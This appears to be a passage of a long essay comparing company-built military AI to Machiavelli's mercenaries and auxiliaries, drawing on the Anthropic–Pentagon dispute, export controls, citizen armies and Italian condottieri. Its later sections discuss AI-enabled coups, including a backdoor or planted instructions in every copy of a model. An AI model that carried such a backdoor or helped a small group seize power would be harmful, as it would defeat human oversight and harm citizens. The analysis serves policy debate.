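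An obvious remedy, which Emil Michael favours for the Pentagon, is to use more than one model. If 50 of the copies come from a second supplier, whose model refuses just as often but independently of the first, the chance of losing all 100 together falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The client will lose at least half its force about 2 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as before, but most commanders would accept that.

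The calculation assumes that the two suppliers fail for unrelated reasons. If a country buys from two American companies, a single order from Washington could stop both. A second American supplier therefore gives the country very little protection against such an order.

### Foreign clients and the government behind the supplier

Company AI comes closest to Machiavelli's definition of an auxiliary force when a foreign state buys it from an American company, because the company answers to another government, that of the United States. Many states are in this position or may soon be. NATO, for example, has acquired Palantir's Maven Smart System.

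The US government has already used its authority over a supplier in this way. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by turning them off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which required a separate licence for access by any "foreign person" anywhere and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

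The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Export-control experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) pointed out that companies generally don't export their models but let customers reach them remotely, which the regulations don't cover. The article also reported that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it the same day. For a foreign defence ministry that relies on a hosted model, the company's obedience matters more than whether the government would have won in court.

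The government lifted the last of these controls at the end of June, but selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June, while Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over wider access for partners at home and abroad, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Some Indian government agencies had reportedly received access to Mythos shortly before. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to give its GPT-5.6 Sol model first to partners the administration had approved. Washington thus had a say in who received the two companies' strongest models, and in what order.

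Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* offers a calmer reading of the episode, in which the administration wanted to shut the model down for everybody, Americans included, and export controls were the easiest way to do it. Future restrictions, it argues, should be narrower. It adds that Europe has relied on American software for twenty years without much harm, and that its dependence on AI is no different in kind.

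Foreign customers were probably caught up in a quarrel about something else, so it is fair to say that the order was not an attack on allies. But Machiavelli's test is who has authority over the troops, and a ruler who withdraws his army for unrelated reasons still leaves his host undefended. The comparison with ordinary software works better for Gmail than for a system that picks targets, because an enemy is unlikely to exploit an email outage by attacking.

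Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more pessimistic, warning that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually narrow the choices of countries such as Japan and South Korea, in defence and other fields, while their formal sovereignty looks intact. This danger develops more slowly than the one Machiavelli had in mind, and it doesn't require anyone to give an order. A government may not plan an operation if it knows that its supplier's home state disapproves.

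### Whether a company can be a prince at home

The United States buys most of its AI from companies that it governs, so this AI is an auxiliary force only if a company can count as a prince. Some people have come close to saying that it can. In an America First Policy Institute article on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Joel Thayer argues that no company should be able to "dictate the terms of war". He thinks the limits Anthropic wanted were so vague that they could have given it more authority over the Pentagon than a private firm should have. He also worries that Anthropic could press other contractors, such as Palantir, in the same way.

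Thayer's complaint is recognisably the one Machiavelli made about auxiliaries, that the state's forces would depend on someone who doesn't take its orders. But Thayer expects the dispute to end with the government using another AI system. Schneier on Security is much less sympathetic to the Pentagon but agrees that it has plenty of options. Capua could not have dismissed the Roman legions and brought in another army, which is roughly what the Pentagon did with Anthropic, although the change took more than six months.

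A prince who sends auxiliaries is not normally subject to the host's courts, whereas Anthropic had to challenge its blacklisting in American courts. UnHerd printed a line about the dispute in which a company is "either an instrument to the state" or "a pirate ship to be scuttled". Neither describes a prince, because both are things the sovereign may use or destroy.

A company would start to count as a prince in its own country if it could refuse the government something important, and the government could neither find a substitute nor force it to comply. One developer might get far enough ahead of the rest that the government would have no substitute. It is harder to imagine the government being unable to force a company whose offices, staff and data centres are within reach of American law. For the US government, then, company AI looks more like a mercenary force with an unusually strong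 bargaining position than like an auxiliary one, though the same model can be an auxiliary force for a US ally.

### Companies without armies

In Machiavelli's account, a ruler who invites in auxiliaries becomes their captive because the army that won his war is still in his territory. An AI company has no army to garrison a city and no territory to draw reinforcements from. If the danger of auxiliaries is what they do after a victory, a company appears unable to pose it.

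The simplest reply, for foreign clients, is that the government behind the company has an army even if the company doesn't. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a government strong enough to threaten its ally could do so before the ally bought any AI. Control over a model does give that government an easier way to apply pressure without sending soldiers.

Companies have occasionally had armies, too. In Polytechnique Insights' *Is there anything new about 'surrogate' warfare?*, Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, gives the example of the East India Company. Britain empowered it to administer territory in India and to use mercenaries to protect its property. This shows that a company can become something like a prince, but it needs soldiers and land to govern. No AI developer has either, and none seems likely to get them soon.

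A better reply is that a state can lose control of a war without losing any territory. Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli study surrogate warfare, in which a state hands some or all of its fighting to somebody else. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, says technology has become "a surrogate in its own right", especially as AI makes weapons more autonomous. In King's College London's *The shortcomings of relying on technology and other surrogates*, Krieg warns that states which rely too heavily on surrogates eventually lose control over how the surrogates perform and how the conflict turns out. He was talking about Libya, Syria and Yemen.

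Krieg's surrogates differ from auxiliaries in that the state using them is usually the stronger party. The United States trained and armed the Mujahideen in Afghanistan, whereas Capua had to ask Rome for help. If even a strong patron tends to lose control of its surrogates, a client that never had full control of its auxiliaries is unlikely to do better.

Losing control in this sense is much less drastic than losing a city, and that affects Machiavelli's ranking. He put auxiliaries below mercenaries because they could conquer their host at once. A supplier that raises its prices or insists on its terms does less damage than a hired army that flees mid-battle. The worst a foreign client has to fear from a hosted model is a shutdown during a war, which looks more like desertion than conquest. Another prince would make the decision, as with auxiliaries, but the harm would be the kind Machiavelli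 expected from mercenaries.

If the model kept working, its effectiveness would be the danger, just as Machiavelli thought the valour of auxiliaries made them dangerous. A foreign government might, for instance, have a supplier adjust a model so that its advice served that government's interests instead of the client's. The better the model had been until then, the longer the client's officers would go on trusting it.

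## The case that company AI is equipment

An army that buys its rifles from a private company is still the state's own army. Machiavelli defined own arms by who the soldiers are, and his chapters on the kinds of arms in *The Prince* don't discuss where a militia got its pikes. Governments have since bought guns, ships, aircraft and software from private makers, and hardly anyone thinks this turned their soldiers into mercenaries. If company AI is one more such purchase, then anyone who compares it to mercenaries or auxiliaries is mistaking a weapon for a soldier. American officers who use a model under American law are an American force, whoever trained the model.

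This reading also accounts for the fact that the model, unlike a mercenary, draws no pay and wins no contracts. On this reading, the company is an arms merchant and the model is its product.

Pentagon officials have argued much the same about AI, though nobody seems to have put it in Machiavelli's terms. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys. He thought the same should hold for Claude, according to CBS News. In Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026), Michael said that a company can't sell AI to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things". The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

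### Any lawful use

Hegseth had already made this view a purchasing rule. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memo dated 9 January, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

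The argument for the rule is that the law and the department's own regulations already limit what the forces may do, and officers answer for breaking them. A supplier's usage policy adds a second set of limits, written by people outside the chain of command. Michael told Pirate Wires that his department and regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration already had all kinds of restrictions and safety tests. He told SecurityWeek that he spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and that the company offered an exception for each. He said he gave up on exceptions because he couldn't predict everything the department might use AI for over the next 20 years.

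Michael is right that nobody can list every permitted use in advance, and that an attack is a bad time to ask a company for an exception. But Anthropic's terms ruled out only domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said these made up about 1% of uses and, as far as he knew, nobody in the field had run into either limit. A short list of prohibitions is easier to work with than a long list of permissions, although Michael's scenarios suggest that the two sides couldn't easily agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

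Amodei objected to the rule mainly because the law is out of date. The government can legally buy data about Americans' movements and associations from private firms. Until recently it could do little with so much data, but AI can now analyse all of it. He conceded that Congress should settle this, rather than a company and the Pentagon. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders reach a similar conclusion on Schneier on Security, with more sympathy for the Pentagon. They point out that tanks and hand grenades have no ethical guard rails, and that the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs. They argue that if the public objects to how the Pentagon uses those products, it needs new laws.

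Congress would have to know what the forces are doing before it could write those laws. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a July letter that the department had told Congress almost nothing about its AI contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

The rule also can't do everything Hegseth wants. Anthropic restricted Claude both in its contract and through safeguards built into the model, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) explained. New contract language removes only the contractual restrictions, and Michael seems to have been at least as worried about the safeguards. He told Fortune that he had imagined the software going down, or "some refusal" occurring, in the next fight. Equipment such as a rifle can't refuse, so the rule shows that the Pentagon wants AI to be equipment, but not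 that AI already is.

### Whether another model would do

Schneier and Sanders also argue that AI models have become commodities. The leading companies overtake each other every few months by small margins, and users prefer the best model to the second or even the tenth best only about six times in ten. A buyer in such a market needn't accept a supplier's conditions. If every large company refused to sell, the Pentagon could still use its open-weight models.

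At the time, defence officials sounded less confident. One told Axios that they were still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now", and that the company was "that good". Amodei said officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back by six months, a year or longer, though he had an obvious interest in repeating this. Schneier and Sanders were right that the Pentagon could switch, but its move away from Claude was slow. Their six-in-ten figure was a poor guide to how hard switching would be, because it measures which answers users like, not how much work it takes to move a targeting system to another model.

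Even if models are easy to replace, that doesn't make them equipment. When one captain's contract (condotta) ran out, an Italian city could hire another, but the new captain was still a mercenary. Having many suppliers is a reason to fear each of them less, whether they supply equipment or mercenaries.

### Rifles, aircraft and updates

Unlike a rifle's maker, the maker of a hosted model has a policy on how the army may use it and alters it after the sale. But much military equipment now depends on its makers for years after delivery, so these differences don't clearly separate hosted models from equipment.

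GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Defense Department can't maintain its weapons without technical data and other intellectual property from the companies that developed them. The F-35 fighter is an extreme example. Three of the armed services depend on contractors for approved repairs to the aircraft, and the contractors decide what the repairs cost and how long they take, according to The Maritime Executive. As late as March 2025, the Pentagon didn't own an illustrated list of the aircraft's parts. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the current support contract, which runs to 2028, rewards the supply of parts, not the number of aircraft fully fit for their missions.

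Depending heavily on a manufacturer can be expensive and dangerous, but it doesn't turn the product into a soldier. The F-35's contractor earns its bonus whether or not the aircraft are ready to fight, and Machiavelli would have seen the resemblance to a mercenary. Yet nobody calls the US Air Force a mercenary force because it flies the F-35.

Aircraft makers also limit how buyers use their products. flyingpenguin's *DisInfo 101*, an angry blog post about the Boeing comparison, points to the thousands of pages of technical orders that come with a military aircraft and set its load limits, its flight envelope and the weapons it can carry. This is true but only partly answers Hegseth, because a load limit is there to keep the wing from breaking and doesn't restrict which country a pilot may bomb.

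Anthropic's two restrictions fall on different sides of this line. Amodei defended the one on autonomous weapons mostly on engineering grounds, saying that current models aren't reliable enough and might shoot civilians or friendly troops. That is fairly close to a manufacturer setting a load limit, though he also worried about who would oversee a large army of drones, which is not an engineering question. The restriction on surveillance has nothing to do with reliability. Amodei feared that the model would do the job well, so the company was judging what the state should do.

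When CBS put the Boeing comparison to Amodei, he answered that generals understand aircraft because they have been around for a long time, whereas AI is new and changes much faster. He said the computing power that goes into models doubles every four months, which would be an eightfold increase each year. The difference is one of degree, but it is large under Hegseth's memo, in which he wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A state that needs new versions that often is paying for a continuing service. Hegseth also tells programme managers to insist on modular systems, so that other firms can replace components without the main contractor's help. That would make AI more like equipment that the state controls, and less like the F-35.

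### David and Saul's armour

In his chapter on auxiliaries, Machiavelli tells a story in which the arms of others are literally equipment. David offers to fight Goliath, and King Saul gives him his own armour and weapons to encourage him. David puts them on, says he cannot use them, and asks to fight with his sling and knife. Machiavelli concludes that the arms of others "fall from your back", "weigh you down" or "bind you fast".

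Machiavelli probably meant Saul's armour, which David refused, as a figure for borrowed troops, since he goes straight on to the French king's Swiss infantry. The story doesn't prove that he would have counted a purchased weapon among the arms of others. But he says that the arms of others fall from your back, weigh you down or bind you, and equipment can fail its owner in similar ways. A supplier can withdraw a hosted model, an aircraft can become a burden if its owner can't repair it, and a usage policy can restrict what a client does. None of these failures requires ambition or disloyalty, so calling AI equipment answers Machiavelli's fear of betrayal but not his fear of dependence.

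David's own complaint in the Bible is that he has not "proved" the armour, meaning that he has never tried it out. Machiavelli leaves out that David then cut off Goliath's head with Goliath's own sword. Years later, on the run from Saul, David was glad to get the same sword back from a priest. Somebody else had made it, but by then David had full control over it.

### Weapons that plan and refuse

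Crootof (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that international law judges weapons by their design and soldiers by their conduct. States therefore review weapons before fielding them, but govern soldiers through training and punishment. The choice of category can decide whether an autonomous system is legal, because armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. If the law treats the system as a weapon, it meets this requirement as long as somebody can use it in a way that respects the distinction. If the law treated it as a combatant, it would have to make the distinction itself, which Crootof thought no system could yet do.

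Defenders of autonomous weapons prefer to class them as equipment rather than combatants. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to tell civilians from soldiers falls on combatants, and that critics who say autonomous weapons can't do this have misunderstood the duty. Crootof noticed that people on both sides of the debate switch between the two categories when it suits them, and admitted in Just Security that she had done it herself.

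The Pentagon and Anthropic also switch between treating AI as equipment and treating it as something like a soldier. Hegseth compares Claude to an aeroplane, which doesn't plan campaigns, but his memo sets up a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Amodei told CBS that Claude "has a personality" and compared AI's judgement with that of human soldiers, but he has also said, according to CBS News, that Anthropic doesn't see itself as having an operational role.

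A machine doesn't become a soldier just by choosing targets. Since the 1980s, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that can fire at incoming missiles by itself, and people still consider it equipment. Navy officers can describe its whole task before they switch it on.

Planning is different because the officer supplies a goal and the system works out the steps, some of which may never have occurred to him. He gives up some discretion, part of it to whoever trained the system. Refusal matters less than it first seems, since a safety catch also stops a gun from firing, and armies value it. But a soldier knows when the catch is on, while an officer often can't know in advance which requests a model will refuse, or whether next month's version will refuse the same ones.

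A system that plans takes over part of an officer's work without becoming answerable for it. Machiavelli relied on the law to restrain citizen commanders, but a court can't punish software. Crootof describes a possible case in which an autonomous weapon unexpectedly destroys a hospital. The person who fielded it has committed no war crime, because that requires intention or recklessness, and the weapon can't commit one either. The equipment reading doesn't fit this case well, because it assumes that some officer is responsible for whatever the equipment does.

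### The dog and its handler

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating military AI like a working dog. A dog is trainable and usually reliable, but it can act against its handler's wishes for reasons the handler doesn't fully understand. Wood prefers this to two older comparisons, child soldiers and centaurs. Child soldiers are too unpredictable, and using them is a grave wrong in itself. A centaur is a single creature, half man and half horse, so the comparison makes it easy to overlook the chance that the machine will do something its human partner didn't intend.

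Training shapes how a dog carries out an order as well as whether it obeys. A hunting Labrador told to fetch an object will bolt for it, while a guide dog will fetch it with more care for the person it looks after. Two models could likewise follow the same instruction very differently. The handler's main skill is sensing when the animal is likely to go wrong, which Wood thinks comes more from familiarity than from technical knowledge. The handler also decides when to let the dog off the leash and is responsible for what it does then.

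Wood points out several of the comparison's limits. A fault in networked AI can spread to other systems, unlike one dog's mistake. Soldiers can also grow too fond of their machines. He mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Crootof considered animals in 2018 and found that the law barely covers them, but this matters less to Wood, who mainly wants to improve how soldiers work with AI.

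Wood's proposal is compatible with the equipment reading. He holds that machines execute processes rather than act, and he wants handlers to think of AI as a partner because he thinks this will make them more careful. An army's dogs are part of its own forces in any ordinary sense, even if a private kennel bred them.

Company AI fits the comparison badly in one respect, however. Wood warns that a buyer can't expect a trained dog to listen to a stranger. He wants handlers to take part in an AI system's training, learn what mistakes it makes and try to break it. But a company usually trains its model long before any soldier sees it, and under Hegseth's 30-day rule the army would replace the model just as its handlers were getting used to it. That would make it hard to hold handlers responsible for what the model does.

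## The case that an army without citizens cannot be a republic's own

Machiavelli thought that a republic stays free partly because its citizens do its fighting. An army of machines would end that, even if the state owned them completely. A government that trained its own model, with its own engineers and on its own computers, would remove only the danger from outsiders, which Machiavelli also feared. No company could withdraw the model or change the terms of use, and no foreign government could order a company to do so.

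### Armed and free

Machiavelli writes in *The Prince* that a republic "armed with its own arms" is harder for one of its citizens to seize than a republic "armed with foreign arms". Rome and Sparta, he says, "stood for many ages armed and free", and the Swiss of his own day were too. The Thebans, by contrast, made Philip of Macedon captain of their soldiers, and after he won their war he took away their liberty.

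In Machiavelli's dialogue *The Seven Books on the Art of War*, the main speaker, a captain called Fabrizio, argues that foreign soldiers are easier to corrupt than citizens. A powerful man can therefore more easily use them for his own ends, and the people he then has to oppress have no weapons. Fabrizio says that Rome was armed and free for 400 years and Sparta for 800, while many disarmed cities stayed free for less than 40.

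The figures are weak evidence, since Fabrizio doesn't name the disarmed cities or consider what else might have ruined them. Venice also fits the argument poorly. In *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, Machiavelli concedes that liberty lasted longer there than in Rome, although the Venetians kept their common people out of war. He thought this made Venice militarily weak, but that is a separate matter from whether it stayed free. His examples support the claim that citizen soldiers can help keep a republic free, but not the stronger claim that a republic can't be free without them.

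### Why soldiers are a check on rulers

According to the *Discourses*, when the common people of Rome wanted a new law, they shouted in the streets, shut their shops and left the city, or "refused to be enrolled as soldiers". The senate then had to concede something, because it needed them to fight the next war. Machiavelli thought these quarrels produced Rome's best laws and the tribunes, the magistrates who protected the common people.

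Citizens can bargain over laws and policy by refusing to enlist. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order, such as one to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do with his army. A ruler whose army consisted of obedient machines would face neither kind of refusal.

Machiavelli knew that rulers disliked depending on their people in this way. He warned that a people numerous and warlike enough to win an empire is one you "cannot afterwards control at your pleasure", while a people kept few and unwarlike is easy to govern but falls prey to any attacker. Rulers have therefore had to accept some unruliness at home in exchange for strength abroad. Capable AI forces would remove this trade-off, because the army could be strong while the people stayed harmless, so the republican objection grows stronger as the technology improves.

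Florentine republicans also believed that service benefited citizens, because military discipline formed the virtues a republic needs, such as austerity and patriotism (Castillo Vegas, 2010, *Ciudadanía y milicia en el republicanismo florentino*). This claim is harder to test than the point about refusal, and plenty of people learn to be good citizens without joining an army.

### A prince's own arms

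Machiavelli's definition of own arms covers a prince's soldiers as well as a republic's. Cesare Borgia's soldiers were his own, and they served one man. The distinction between a prince's own arms and a republic's is a reconstruction that Machiavelli doesn't make himself, but *The Art of War* contains a good example of the difference.

Machiavelli writes that the emperors Augustus and Tiberius disarmed the Roman people to rule them more easily. They kept permanent armies on the frontiers and stationed the Praetorian Guard beside the city to hold the people and the senate in check. These troops were the emperors' own arms, since they were neither borrowed from another ruler nor hired from a mercenary captain, but they were no longer the republic's own.

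An AI force that a government fully owned could be in the same position. It would obey the state, and in that sense it would be neither mercenary nor auxiliary. But whoever controlled the government would control the force, and the citizens would have no part in it.

The Praetorians were less convenient for the emperors than such a force would be. They grew insolent, and the armies gave the empire to whomever they wished and took it away again. Even an emperor who had disarmed his people still depended on some armed men. If a model reliably did as it was told, he could do without them too. (Whether models are that reliable is another matter.)

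The argument applies to the extent that machines replace the people who would otherwise have to carry out an order, so it doesn't cover an officer who uses a model to summarise reports, since he can still refuse an order.

### States that no longer need soldiers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion without drawing on Machiavelli. They argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. The need for a motivated army, for instance, encouraged states to extend political rights and pay for schools. A government also can't do too much harm to the people it recruits as police and soldiers, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. AI would weaken this restraint, and it might let a state detect and stop protests before they grew.

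This could happen without anyone plotting it. A government might automate its forces only because its rivals were doing so. Elections could continue, but officials would have less reason to care what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by sources such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so depend less on their citizens.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway found oil and stayed a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive when a state depends less on taxes. But Norway still needs its people as workers and conscripts, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens at all.

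Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that once cheap firearms allowed a commoner to kill a knight, monarchies had to offer people rights in exchange for military service. In its account, the mass army "essentially created modern citizenship" and made governments more cautious about going to war, but swarms of uncrewed weapons break the link between war and the people's consent.

That history is too simple, since the tsars raised enormous conscript armies from people with hardly any rights. A commenter on the forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objects that liberty came from a large class of well-trained yeomen, not from conscripts whom a ruler could easily replace. This is closer to Machiavelli's view, since he admired a Roman general for asking the senate's permission to go home and look after his farm. The objection also suggests that soldiers have bargaining power only when they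 are hard to replace, and machines would make nearly all of them easy to replace.

Severini's Palladium essay *War by Other Means* (2026) begins with an attack near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024. A Ukrainian brigade used armed ground vehicles and drones to overrun Russian positions, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Soldiers piloted the machines remotely, and any of them could have refused, so this was not yet an army without people. But Severini expects machines to take over more of the fighting. He calls draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny "solved problems when robots predominate".

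Severini, though, expects power to pass from citizens mainly to the companies that make the machines, rather than to governments. He thinks nationalising those companies would not help, because their value lies in innovating quickly and the staff of a nationalised Anthropic could leave for another laboratory. If he is right, a state that stops depending on its citizens will depend on its suppliers instead, and an AI force that is purely a prince's own will be rare.

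His argument works best for a state competing with other great powers, because it needs the newest models. A government that mainly wanted to control its own unarmed population could probably manage with an older model.

Suppliers can also restrain a government. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans did so in a small way, as a soldier's refusal might once have done. It is a poor substitute, because nobody elected Anthropic and its terms can change. Still, a government that took full control of the weights would escape this restraint along with its dependence on the supplier, so fixing one of Machiavelli's worries could make the other worse.

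### Coups with few conspirators

A small group might also use AI to seize power quickly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that traditional coups need many conspirators, whereas a few people with very advanced AI might be enough. Its hypothetical plotters are a company executive and some trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model.

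Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it and keeping quiet, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 do so is about 0.5 per cent. If the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 59 per cent. The first figure is too low, because real officers influence one another and tend to join a coup they expect to succeed, but a plot that needs fewer people still gives fewer of them a chance to stop it.

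*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers two dangers from automated armies. A dictator could build an army and police force that were totally loyal to him and use them to put down uprisings. Or somebody else could take over the systems through a cyberattack, a hidden backdoor or instructions that an insider had planted. Fabrizio's ambitious citizen had to win over soldiers, who might report him, whereas someone who put a backdoor in a model would have it in every copy without having to win any of them over.

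These scenarios are hypothetical, since no government yet has machines that could seize and hold a capital without the help of thousands of people. The coup argument is a reason to decide who may command such forces before anyone builds them.

### Professional soldiers and obedient subjects

Professional armies had already loosened the tie between citizens and soldiers. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and Americans kept the vote. Severini himself observes that nuclear weapons, computers and precision targeting had made mass armies less valuable.

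Machiavelli would not have approved of professional armies either. Fabrizio says a well-ordered republic never lets its citizens make war their profession, and that Rome replaced the men in its legions every 15 years. By that standard, many modern democracies have gone without arms of their own for decades, yet they have stayed free. This is strong evidence against the idea that citizens today owe their rights mainly to military service.

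The objection that republics already rely on professional armies is weaker against the argument that soldiers can refuse orders. A professional soldier is still a citizen, usually with family among the people he might be ordered to shoot, and even a small professional army contains thousands of people who could say no. It is still unclear how few soldiers a republic can have before this check stops working. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of human participation in general is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

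A second objection is that armed subjects have often served tyrants. In *The Art of War*, critics of citizen armies point out that the Romans lost their liberty through their own arms. Many twentieth-century dictators fought their wars with conscripts. Machiavelli has Fabrizio answer that tyranny comes from bad institutions, not from arming citizens. But if he is right, perhaps a republic with good institutions could safely own an AI army too.

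A defender of citizen soldiers can reply that institutions work through people, and that a court ruling against a president means little if the people with weapons ignore it. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the government found others who would. Soldiers' refusal is evidently an unreliable check, but the objection doesn't show that a republic could safely give it up, because even a tyrant has to worry about whether his men will obey.

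### Machines that obey the law

Engineers might give the machines the ability to refuse orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, propose that AI agents in high-stakes government work should refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users without any such limit.

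O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan take their main example from a dissent by US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to kill a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. A court can't punish AI commandos, so their obedience to the law would have to come from their training. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress should fund government AI agents only if the government first proves that the agents follow the law. They insist on this most firmly for domestic powers such as surveillance, policing and imprisonment.

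The law has some advantages over a company's own ethical rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* points out that it comes from a small set of recognised sources and has procedures for settling disputes about what it means. If the training worked, law-following machines might even be a better check on a ruler than soldiers, because every copy of the model would refuse an illegal order, while perhaps only a few brave soldiers would.

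*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls its proposal only a first step, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) agrees that there is "no playbook" yet. Somebody still has to choose the laws, decide what a model should do when the law is unclear, and make sure that no secret phrase switches the restraint off. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If his interpretation binds the model, he can tell it what is legal, even though it is supposed to restrain him.

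The law may also be wicked. A reader commenting on *Law-Following AI 3* objects that in the 1940s a law-following AI would have handed over Jews to the Nazis, because that was lawful. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that the law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour and would probably add some ethical training. That would bring back the disagreement over whose ethics the model should follow.

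Even a perfect law-following model would replace only part of what Rome's citizen soldiers did. It could refuse an illegal order, but the Romans who refused to enlist were trying to get new laws rather than enforce old ones. A law-following army would fight every lawful war, however unpopular, and citizens who opposed the war could resist it only through their votes, taxes and work.

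## How far Italy's mercenaries deserved Machiavelli's verdict

Comparing AI companies to Machiavelli's mercenaries assumes that he described mercenaries fairly. But he was arguing for Florence to replace its hired troops with a militia. Historians who have since read the contracts and payrolls mostly think better of the captains than he did, though they have also found many men who robbed or abandoned their employers.

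### Who came back to Florence

In the usual history of Florence's army, which owes a lot to Machiavelli, the city hired strangers for a season, dismissed them all in the autumn and started again the next year. Caferro (2017), in *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure*, checked this account against fourteenth-century budgets that list the captains. For three armies that Florence raised in major wars, he counted the mercenary captains who had worked for the city before.

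| Army | Mercenary captains | Had already served Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Against Milan, 1351 | 40 | 22 (55 per cent) |
| Before the battle of Cascina, 1369 | 94 | 63 (67 per cent) |
| Against the papacy, 1376 | 45 | 33 (73 per cent) |

Most of the returning captains in 1376 had already served at least five years. Their contracts ran for only four to six months, so Florence and the captains had renewed them repeatedly. Nino degli Obizzi, an exile from Lucca, served for 16 years. Burchardt da Toro, a German, rose to command all of Florence's forces when Milan threatened the city in 1351. He later worked as an ambassador and seems to have settled into Florentine society.

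Florence kept the contracts short to prevent favouritism and to have regular chances to get rid of bad troops. Officials were applying the same thinking that limited the city's chief magistrates to two months in office.

Long service did not guarantee loyalty, however. Gottfried Roher joined Florence's army in 1334 and served for 20 years without a break, so anyone reading the payrolls would have taken him for one of the city's most faithful captains. But in 1354 he left for a free company (a mercenary band that made war on its own account), which extorted a large bribe from Florence and other cities.

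The economists Leeson and Piano (2020), in *The golden age of mercenaries*, are much harsher about the captains. They quote the historian Michael Mallett, who wrote that a condottiere "rarely served the same masters for two contracts in succession". That doesn't fit Caferro's payrolls. The two accounts probably differ partly because they cover different mercenaries. Florence kept a core of small bands for years, but from the 1360s it also hired large companies that had formed elsewhere, and such companies did much of the plundering that Leeson and Piano describe.

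### Permanent armies

By the middle of the fifteenth century most Italian states had gone further and kept mercenaries on salary in peacetime, with officials to pay and supervise them. Florence was the main exception. *Machiavelli's Art of War* (Colish, 1998) reports Mallett's view that this coloured Machiavelli's opinion of mercenaries. If so, Machiavelli judged the whole Italian system by Florence, which was one of its worst employers.

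Florence's military may not have been so bad either. Ansani (2018), in *Military archives of Renaissance Florence*, studied the accounts and resolutions of the city's two war offices from the last quarter of the fifteenth century. He concluded that Florence had the men, knowledge and money to fight effectively well before Machiavelli joined its chancery. He suspects that historians who called the city backward relied more on Machiavelli's prejudice than on the archives.

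Good administration didn't stop Charles VIII of France from marching through Italy in 1494, and Machiavelli blamed hired troops for his success. But Charles ruled one large kingdom, while Italy was divided among five rival powers on the eve of the invasion, by Machiavelli's own count. The French army also depended on mercenaries, its Swiss infantry, as Machiavelli complains in *The Prince*. Hired soldiers fought on the winning side, which is hard to reconcile with calling them useless.

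### The dead at Anghiari and Zagonara

Machiavelli accused mercenary captains of arranging battles so that hardly anyone got hurt. His most famous example, in the *History of Florence* he finished in 1525, is the battle of Anghiari in 1440, where Florence and its allies defeated the army of Milan. He claimed that in four hours of fighting "only one man died", after falling off his horse and being trampled.

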